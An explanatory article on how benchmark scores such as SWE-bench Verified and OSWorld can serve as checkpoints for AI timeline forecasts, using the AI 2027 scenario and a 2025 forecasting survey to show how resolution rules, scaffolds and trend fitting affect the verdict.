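# Using benchmark scores to check AI timeline forecasts

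## Benchmarks, milestones and SWE-bench Verified

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the coding at an AI company. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates. One example is in the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance of arriving only after 2085.

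A forecast like that is hard to evaluate because the event happens only once and may be decades away. Lifland's distribution would be consistent with AI taking over all coding in 2029 or in 2045. People who want the forecast to help them prepare cannot wait to see whether it was right. The AI Futures Project argues that following trends and modelling what drives them leaves people less unprepared and makes it easier to take in new evidence.

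Benchmark scores are the most convenient evidence of that kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. AI companies publish scores on the popular ones with almost every new model. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic set two records on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Google and OpenAI released competing models in between. A forecaster who expects automated coding in 2027 can therefore write down the score that the best system should reach by mid-2025 if that expectation is right, so that anyone can start checking the forecast two years early.

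The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the procedure. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory and later compares it with events. If events follow roughly the same course at a different speed, the forecaster estimates that speed and stretches or compresses the rest of the trajectory to match. This adjustment is the weak point because it assumes that whatever held back the score will also hold back the predicted event. A score can be low for unrelated reasons, such as a broken test.

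### Checkpoints and milestones

An AI timeline forecast predicts when a capability milestone, meaning a particular real-world ability, will arrive. One milestone is Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A checkpoint is a benchmark score that the forecaster predicts for a stated date, such as 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, to test the longer forecast before its end date.

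Anyone can check whether the checkpoint has been met by looking up a published score. The milestone requires a judgment about what a company would do if it faced a choice that it may never face, and a score on a set of bug reports can't determine that. More ambitious measures have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's model originally forecast the arrival of Automated Coder by extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The group conceded in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

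The milestone has also changed over time. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a 2025 research supplement, gave dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. That is a somewhat higher bar than Automated Coder, so dates for the two milestones are not interchangeable.

Forecasters also disagree about how much a checkpoint reveals. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research institute Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch, a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a proxy for progress. Two forecasters who differ in this way could agree on next year's scores and still predict the milestone decades apart.

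### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast with checkpoints of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025. The project credits Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean with the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting it to be more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and speed up the company's own research in 2026. During 2027 they go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". *AI 2027* includes dated, numerical predictions so that others can evaluate them later. These include a $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025, algorithmic progress 50% faster thanks to AI assistants in early 2026, and the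 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI this powerful, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They had more confidence in the forecast up to the end of 2026, which relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. A checkpoint in 2025 therefore tests those trends, but it provides little direct evidence about the later part of the story, in which AI accelerates AI research and progress becomes faster than the trends predict.

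### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a score

SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share their projects' code in repositories. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature files an issue, and a programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

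A task runs as follows:

1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix.
2. It edits the code and hands in a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.
3. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. Some of these failed on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the patch solves the problem. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken something else.
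4. The task counts as solved only if every one of these tests passes. There is no partial credit.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a clear example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. A patch succeeds if it passes this test and doesn't break the others, even if it looks nothing like the human fix.

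Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit. The average repository in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changed 33 lines. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose the files it saw, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited.

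### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, but found some tasks that hardly any system could solve fairly. One task's hidden test required a warning whose exact wording did not appear in the issue. So OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a cleaner version, and had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 random tasks from the original set.

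Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or higher on either question, so a single reviewer could remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Allowing for overlap and a few other defects, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. It kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then picked the rest at random to reach 500. The final set still included some faulty tasks.

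Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of them would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 more than an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate*, note that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% as bug fixes. A score of 85% therefore means 425 repairs, most of them small and clearly described, in public projects whose code a large model has very likely seen in training. That skill is economically useful, but much narrower than "software engineering".

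### Whose score it is

A language model cannot take this test without a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic therefore says that SWE-bench measures an "agent", meaning the model and its scaffold together. Scores can vary a lot with the scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. The spread has narrowed with better models, though Brand and Denain still report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified without a custom scaffold and 70.2% with one. SWE-bench's main leaderboard includes all kinds of systems, from simple loops to set-ups that make several attempts and review them. A separate "bash only" comparison is used to judge the language models themselves.

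Not all evaluators use the full 500 tasks, because some tasks do not run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch itself uses 484. Omitting these tasks matters less than the choice of scaffold. Epoch estimates that its 16 missing tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and the real effect is probably far smaller, since systems have solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

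### Top scores, 2023 to 2025

The record of top scores comes from several sources. For late 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Elevates Performance on SWE-bench Verified* (Ding, 2024) reports 49% for Anthropic's upgraded model and 45% for the previous best. Epoch AI provides the figures from before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. InfoQ's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the top position in autumn 2025. Its score comes from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), a compilation of Anthropic's announcements. The last entry is from ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*.

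| Date | Model or agent | Score | Benchmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | SWE-bench (2,294 tasks) | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, Agentless scaffold | 33.2% | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 49% | SWE-bench Verified | Ding |
| Late 2024 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI |
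| December 2024 | o3 | 71.7% | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | SWE-bench Verified | AI Futures Project |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | SWE-bench Verified | Keenable |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | SWE-bench Verified | ITPro |

The rise in scores from 2023 to August 2024 overstates how much models improved, because the benchmark changed in between. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the Verified set, so changing the tasks alone roughly doubled its score. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI found that scores were also higher on Verified when it compared tasks of equal difficulty, which is consistent with its view that the original set underestimated models by including problems they had no fair chance of solving.

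Progress on SWE-bench Verified is very uneven. o3 raised the top score by 16.7 points, compared with 9.2 points added in all of 2025. Small differences in the table deserve little weight. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up on the benchmark, gives the best score of August 2025 as 74.9%, which differs from the table's 74.5% by only two tasks out of 500.

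The miss on the AI 2027 checkpoint was much larger than that. AI 2027 starts from a best score of 72% and forecast a gain of 13 points within a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. The 421 people in a survey described by Epoch AI, many of them early in AI careers, were also too optimistic, with a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to score above 80%, came out in November 2025 and still solved about 20 fewer tasks than AI 2027 had forecast for that summer.

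## What makes a benchmark forecast checkable

People can compare published scores with the same published targets and still reach very different conclusions, as happened with AI 2027. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) concluded that the scenario's first benchmark targets might take twice as long to reach as forecast, which would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that AI had essentially reached the same targets, only weeks late. On SWE-bench Verified, the July post used a top score of 75% and the October post used 82%. Better models account for only about two of those seven points, and the rest arose because the October post counted a system that made several attempts at each task.

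Forecasters can avoid such arguments with resolution criteria, the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. For a benchmark score, they need to settle at least the following:

- the best score when the forecaster makes the forecast
- the exact date
- the version of the benchmark, and how many of its tasks a result must cover
- the scaffold
- whether the system gets one attempt or several
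- whose test results count
- whether unreleased models count

AI 2027 settled few of these. Its footnotes, in the copy Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the 85% on SWE-bench Verified only as a forecast for "mid-2025 agents" and add a second target, 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The scenario includes two reference points for OSWorld, 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent and 70% for a skilled non-expert human, but none for SWE-bench Verified.

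### The starting score

A forecast of 85% predicts more progress if the best score today is 62% than if it is 72%. Readers of AI 2027 had at least four starting scores to choose from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 62.3% with one attempt per task, and 70.3% when Anthropic let it make several attempts and picked the best. The top entry on the official leaderboard, from Augment Code, had scored 65.4%. The AI Futures Project used 72% when it graded its own forecast.

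The 72% starting score is probably o3's 71.7%, rounded. But Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who organised the 2025 forecasting survey, excluded o3's score in *AI 2025 Forecasts* because it was the best of five attempts. If the 72% does come from o3, the AI Futures Project compared a starting score from the best of five attempts with a final score from one attempt, which makes progress look slower than it was. Epoch AI's account of the survey, however, lists 71.7% as the starting score for people who answered after OpenAI announced o3.

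A starting score can also be out of date. The organisers told respondents that the best result on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 35%. They later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

### The date

AI 2027 did not define "mid-2025". The July post took it literally and found both scores well short. One co-author replied that every date in the scenario meant the end of its period, which for mid-2025 was the end of August, and conceded that the team had never made this clear. The difference is large for such a short forecast. AI 2027 came out on 3 April, so a gain of 13 points requires 4.3 points a month if the deadline is the start of July, but 2.6 if it is the end of August.

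The forecaster also needs to specify which event the date refers to, because a model's release, the publication of its score and its appearance on a leaderboard can be weeks apart. One commenter on the July post estimated that the official SWE-bench leaderboard ran about three weeks behind submissions.

### One attempt or several

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and 80.2% with several parallel attempts at each. For the higher score, Anthropic discarded the patches that broke tests visible in the repository, and a separate scoring model chose the best of the rest.

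This procedure differs from pass@k, in which the benchmark's own grader checks k attempts and the task counts as solved if any of them passes. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a prediction market based on the survey, excluded pass@k because human programmers can't normally check their work against the hidden tests. Anthropic's procedure doesn't use those tests, so this rule doesn't exclude the 80.2%. The market also limits the AI to the computing power that a human's wages for the same task would buy. That rule might exclude the 80.2%, but Anthropic did not state how many attempts it made.

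The October post argued that several attempts should count because a benchmark measures capability, not cost, and because earlier models could not have reached such scores at any price. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* objected, however, that users could not access the version that earned the higher scores. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* said the company chose not to pursue this kind of method because the extra cost was unrealistic for everyday use. Aaron Staley commented on the October post that Anthropic's scoring model might not work well outside the projects in SWE-bench.

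Either rule is defensible, but mixing them distorts the result:

| Way of counting | Start, April 2025 | Best by end of August 2025 | Gain (points) | Gain needed for 85% | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 13 | 19% |
| Leaderboard start, one-attempt finish | 65.4% | 74.5% | 9.1 | 19.6 | 46% |
| One attempt throughout | 62.3% | 74.5% | 12.2 | 22.7 | 54% |
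| Several attempts throughout | 70.3% | 80.2% | 9.9 | 14.7 | 67% |
| Leaderboard start, several-attempt finish | 65.4% | 80.2% | 14.8 | 19.6 | 76% |

None of these scores reaches 85%, so the forecast was too high whichever one is used. Depending on which is used, AI achieved between a fifth and three quarters of the forecast gain. The most trustworthy rows are those that apply one rule throughout, which give 54% and 67%.

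### Scaffolds, testers and unreleased models

Scores also depend on who runs the test and how. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested the main models. The same models scored significantly higher. A forecast tied to Epoch's figures could have come true because of the upgrade alone.

A similar problem arises when the starting and final scores come from different testers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's tests of o3, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch's tests. Epoch's best score for o3 was about 18.7%, so the gain over the year was about 17 or 22 points, depending on which starting score is used.

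Forecasts are harder to check when they cover unreleased models. AI 2027 predicts that companies will keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, so the public will learn about progress with a growing delay. Its targets for early 2026 (80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills) describe Agent-1, a model that OpenBrain uses internally before releasing it. If public models fall short of those targets, an outsider can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or a company has a model that meets them but hasn't released it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that a verdict based on public evidence may come late if companies hold back their most powerful systems. The practical solution is to count only released models, so that people outside the companies can show when a forecast is wrong, and to state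 how far ahead the unreleased ones are likely to be.

### When the benchmark changes

In OSWorld, the AI gets control of a virtual Linux computer and an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. When it finishes, a program checks whether the computer is in the right state.

AI 2027 forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. In July 2025, the benchmark's developers replaced it with OSWorld-Verified, changing most of the instructions and the programs that grade them. Epoch AI found that the developers had since changed another 10% of the instructions, and that most people still called the revised benchmark "OSWorld". About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the AI must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The grading program looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so the task becomes impossible if TripAdvisor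 redesigns the page.

The October post compared the forecast with scores on the new version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had just scored 61.4%, and an agent built on GPT-5, which ran each task ten times, scored about 70% a few days later. Staley objected that this was a different benchmark, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36% instead of 28%. The post's author replied that Operator's score had moved the other way, from 38% to 31%, and treated the versions as interchangeable. Staley then withdrew his claim that progress on OSWorld was obviously slower than forecast. But shifts of seven or eight points in opposite directions mean that converting scores between versions could introduce an error larger than the 3.6 points separating Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the target, so they are not evidence that the versions are equivalent.

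The same change made it unclear how Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* would resolve. People were betting on which ten-point band would contain the top score, and a trader asked Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, whether the new version counted. He replied that he would estimate a score on the original or void the question. In the end, results on OSWorld-Verified counted, and the market paid out on 70–80%. Epoch had first reported the final score as 66.3%, which would have made 60–70% the winning band, and later corrected it to 72.6%.

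Naming the version in advance prevents some of this. For Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues specified the 40 tasks published in August 2024, regardless of any later changes by the developers. But exact wording does not help if nobody runs the specified test. RE-Bench, built by the research organisation METR, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Binksmith and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the best score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the result used to resolve the question, 1.13, covered five. The forecasters' median was 1.1, and the result would have fallen below that if the model had averaged less than about 1.03 on the two missing tasks. The choice of tasks matters because their maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average on five tasks ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out.

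### Hit, distance or delay

People who agree on a benchmark score can still grade a forecast in different ways. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among its 69 earlier predictions. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. For the ten predictions made in 2025, giving half credit raises the rate from 20% to 45%. These grades also don't show how late an event was. The 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. The prediction was graded a miss a year later, but it came true after that. The report found that most of its misses were right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

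Readers need to know the starting score to judge a forecast's error. AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 10.5 points too high. A forecast of no progress would have been more accurate if it started from 72%, missing by only 2.5 points, but less accurate if it started from 62.3%, missing by 12.2 points.

The most useful grade for a timeline is its delay in months, but until a model reaches the target, that delay has to be extrapolated. In October 2025, Staley calculated that scores from models allowed several attempts had grown a third more slowly than AI 2027 had forecast. But those scores had risen by only 1.8 points since May, and at that rate the 85% target was still almost seven months away.

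Estimating the pace of the whole scenario from one short delay is riskier still. The July post assumed that a three-month forecast would take six months, and doubled the length of everything that followed. A commenter in October assumed five months instead of four, and moved the scenario's events of January 2027 only to June. A company can cause a one-month delay just by postponing a launch for marketing reasons. In 2026, another commenter estimated that models had reached 85% about 10 to 12 months after the target date. That is at least twice the time the forecast allowed, although the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts overall progress on the scenario at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

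The person who grades a forecast also has to make judgment calls. The AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report both grade their own predictions, though the State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict. Lifland explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) that he stayed anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he was deciding how the questions resolved.

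### The most likely path and the median

A forecast number can be the forecaster's median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, or the mode, which is the single most likely outcome. The two often differ for AI timelines because an event can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, and 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029.

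AI 2027 roughly follows a most likely path. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but the story stayed in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for human-level AI was 2031. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said the team tried to depict what they thought most likely on the main points, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

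A story built by choosing the most likely next step each time tends to move too fast. A step can go only a little faster than expected but much slower, and over a long story the delays add up. A commenter on the October post compared this to an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely single image is completely black, but almost every image this process produces is about half white.

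A co-author described the scenario as the team's best guess *given* the timeline it depicts, so 85% was roughly the score to expect if superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. A lower score is evidence against that timeline, but weaker evidence against Lifland's median of 2031. This does not fully excuse the miss, because the miss was in the part of the scenario that the authors trusted most, and commenters recalled that few people found the 2025 predictions radical.

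Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median can also exaggerate a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with later medians. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was December 2030 by January 2026. That looks like a delay of over three years when compared with 2027, but his median had moved by only about two and a half years.

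### A checkpoint written out in full

AI 2027 could have stated its forecast for SWE-bench Verified in the following form on 3 April 2025. The range and the 80% median are illustrative, since AI 2027 gave neither.

- If superhuman coders are going to arrive in March 2027, the best qualifying score on 31 August 2025 will be 85%. This is a median, with an 80% chance of a score between 77% and 90%. Without that condition, the median is 80%.
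- The best qualifying score today is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3%.
- The benchmark is the set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, and a result must cover at least 475 of them. If the tasks change and nobody publishes a result on the original set, the forecast is void.
- A single model makes one attempt at each task, using a simple scaffold with a command line and a file editor.
- The developer's own published score decides the matter. The forecaster records independent scores separately.
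- The model must be available to the public by 31 August, and its developer must publish the score by 30 September. Unreleased models do not count. The forecaster expects them to be about three months ahead.
- A named judge who has not made a forecast reports whether the score reached 85%, what share of the forecast gain AI achieved and, once a model gets there, how many months late it was.

Under these rules, the July post was six weeks too early for a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2% does not qualify because it took several attempts, and the October post's 82% also came too late. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% does qualify. GPT-5's 74.9%, which covered 477 tasks, might also qualify if OpenAI's scaffold was simple enough. The forecast missed whether or not GPT-5's score counts. AI achieved 54–56% of the forecast gain, and the score fell below the stated range. Someone who thinks several attempts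 should count could write a second checkpoint that starts from 70.3%.

The same wording would have voided the OSWorld forecast unless someone had kept testing new models on the original tasks. Voiding the forecast would have discarded some evidence of progress in computer use. A forecaster could reduce this loss by naming a replacement benchmark in advance, with its own starting score and target.

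## Predicting the score itself

Once the rules specify which score counts, the forecaster has to predict it. Most people extrapolate from past scores. Their prediction depends on the curve they assume and, often more, on which past scores they include.

### Three ways to extend a trend

Suppose s is the best score so far, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and t is the time in months. The constant a fixes the level at the start and b the speed. Three curves are common:

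- A straight line, s = a + bt, adds the same number of points every month.
- An S-curve, ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + bt, is a straight line in logits. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so each month multiplies the odds of solving a typical task by the same factor. The score climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.
- An S-curve with a ceiling, ln(s/(c − s)) = a + bt, levels off at c instead of at 100%. It allows for tasks that no system can solve fairly, for instance because their tests are faulty.

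SWE-bench Verified shows how much the choice matters. The best open-source agent scored 33.2% in August 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the top score reached 62% in December and 70% by early May 2025. (These figures leave out o3's 71.7%, which took five attempts per task.) If August 2024 is month 0, the four scores fall in months 0, 2, 4 and 9, and December 2025 is month 16. An ordinary least-squares fit, with the ceiling set at 90%, gives the following:

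| Curve | Fitted equation | Prediction for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | s = 0.391 + 0.0386t | 101% |
| S-curve | ln(s/(1 − s)) = −0.46 + 0.162t | 89% |
| S-curve with a 90% ceiling | ln(s/(0.9 − s)) = −0.29 + 0.189t | 85% |

The actual score was 80.9%. The straight line predicts an impossible score. The plain S-curve predicts odds of about 8.5 to 1 in month 16, which is a score of 89%. Adding a ceiling to the S-curve removes more than half of its error.

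The 90% ceiling is an assumption, though. Fitting the ceiling along with the other parameters gives about 71%, just above the latest score, because progress slowed between December and May. Until the next model comes out, we can't tell from the scores whether that slowdown is temporary or reflects a permanent ceiling, so an estimate of the ceiling has to come from inspecting the tasks.

The choice of past scores turns out to matter even more than the choice of curve:

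| Scores used in the fit | Straight line | S-curve | S-curve with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, October and December 2024 | 149% | 98% | 89% |
| The same three and May 2025 | 101% | 89% | 85% |
| December 2024 and May 2025 only | 81% | 79% | 78% |

With only the last two scores, all three curves come within three points of the actual score. The crude straight line comes closest, but that was luck. In December 2024, a straight line through the October and December scores would have predicted 140%. The August score may also make the early rise look too steep, since companies' private agents could already have been ahead of the best open-source agent.

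### Why slow early growth misleads

People who think in percentage points tend to underestimate future gains on benchmarks where scores are still low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives this as one reason his early forecasts were too slow. He had treated a move from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, without fully appreciating that under steady progress it is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

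The logit scale bears him out, roughly. Going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 logits, and going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. If a benchmark starts at 2% and gains 0.71 logits in every period, the scores run as follows:

2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60%, 75%, 86%, 93%

A forecaster who extended the first two scores in a straight line would expect 12% when the score is really 42%, which is far too low. Someone who started in the middle and saw the score rise from 42% to 60% would guess too high, expecting 96% two periods later when the score is really 86%.

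Working in logits corrects the shape of the curve, but forecasters still have to estimate how fast scores will rise. They badly underestimated this for MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021 with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The best model had scored about 7% when MATH came out that January. The superforecasters predicted about 13% for June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50%.

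A rise from 7% to 13% roughly doubles the odds, so their forecast took the shape of the curve into account. They expected 0.69 logits of progress and got 2.59. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt, whose own forecast for MATH had been even lower, made new forecasts in mid-2022 for the following July. These did very well, with the results falling at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

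Progress is not always steady, either. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 2% to 24%, a gain of 2.7 logits, when OpenAI announced o3 within two months of the benchmark's publication. The best score a year later was only 0.8 logits higher. Extrapolating from the November 2024 scores would not have predicted the jump, and extrapolating from the jump would have greatly overestimated progress in 2025.

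### What 421 people predicted for 2025

The best record of how people forecast such scores is the survey that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran with the AI Futures Project. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked for the top score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
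|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench sets 0 at the performance of the starting code given to the system and 1 at that of a strong human solution, so its scores are not percentages.

The two near-perfect medians are somewhat suspect. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the AI Futures Project counts 138 ranked participants who answered before the announcement and 275 after. On FrontierMath, the median of the early answers was about 30 points too low, and that of the late answers about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was so accurate because it combined a group that had not seen o3 with a group that overreacted to it. A small group on the forecasting site Metaculus also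 overreacted in early 2025. Its forecasts in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were 65.7% for FrontierMath, 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified and 1.25 for RE-Bench, all too high.

The Epoch researcher who wrote up the results had also expected FrontierMath to pass 50%, and considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle most graduate problems should score near 75%. But those levels are only a rough guide to which problems AI can solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The researcher also admits to giving o3 too much weight.

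On RE-Bench, the people who forecast 1.2 or more expected companies to optimise heavily for tasks of this kind, which give quick feedback and suit reasoning models. Those in the middle relied more on past rates of improvement, and their answers varied with the data they used. Many of those who forecast less than 0.9 offered little more than a guess. Some forecasts were above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, and Epoch suspects that these people had not considered the maximum. The result of 1.13 might be too low, because it came from Gemini 3 Pro and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

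People disagreed about how difficult OSWorld would be. Optimists saw computer use as an engineering problem that time and effort would solve. Pessimists pointed out that it requires understanding images, which language models are weak at. Epoch thinks the pessimists overrated this obstacle, since an AI can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Epoch called the forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result, and the median forecast turned out to be 12.6 points too low.

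The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Epoch read the few dozen explanations people gave and found two likely causes. Some people didn't extrapolate the trend and relied on an impression that the tasks were very hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic published the winning score, for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company managed to set up.

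Many forecasters predicted a score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected the benchmark to saturate. They argued that reasoning models would be especially good at such tasks, that companies were optimising for the benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch considers all three arguments broadly right and finds the actual score of 80% slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty tasks explain the shortfall, because it estimates that 5–10% of tasks are faulty. It suggests that models may just have failed some problems, or that the shortfall may have been due to chance, and concludes that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of the result.

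The forecasters' ranges support this relaxed reading. About 150 respondents gave an 80% interval with their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, and 87% of those intervals contained the result. Good calibration would have put that figure at 80%, so the intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide. On Cybench only 70% of the intervals contained the result, and on FrontierMath 76.5% did.

Good individual forecasters also missed in different directions. Cotra finished third overall, but she writes on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. Her worst error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. It reached about $30 billion. The median respondent predicted $16 billion.

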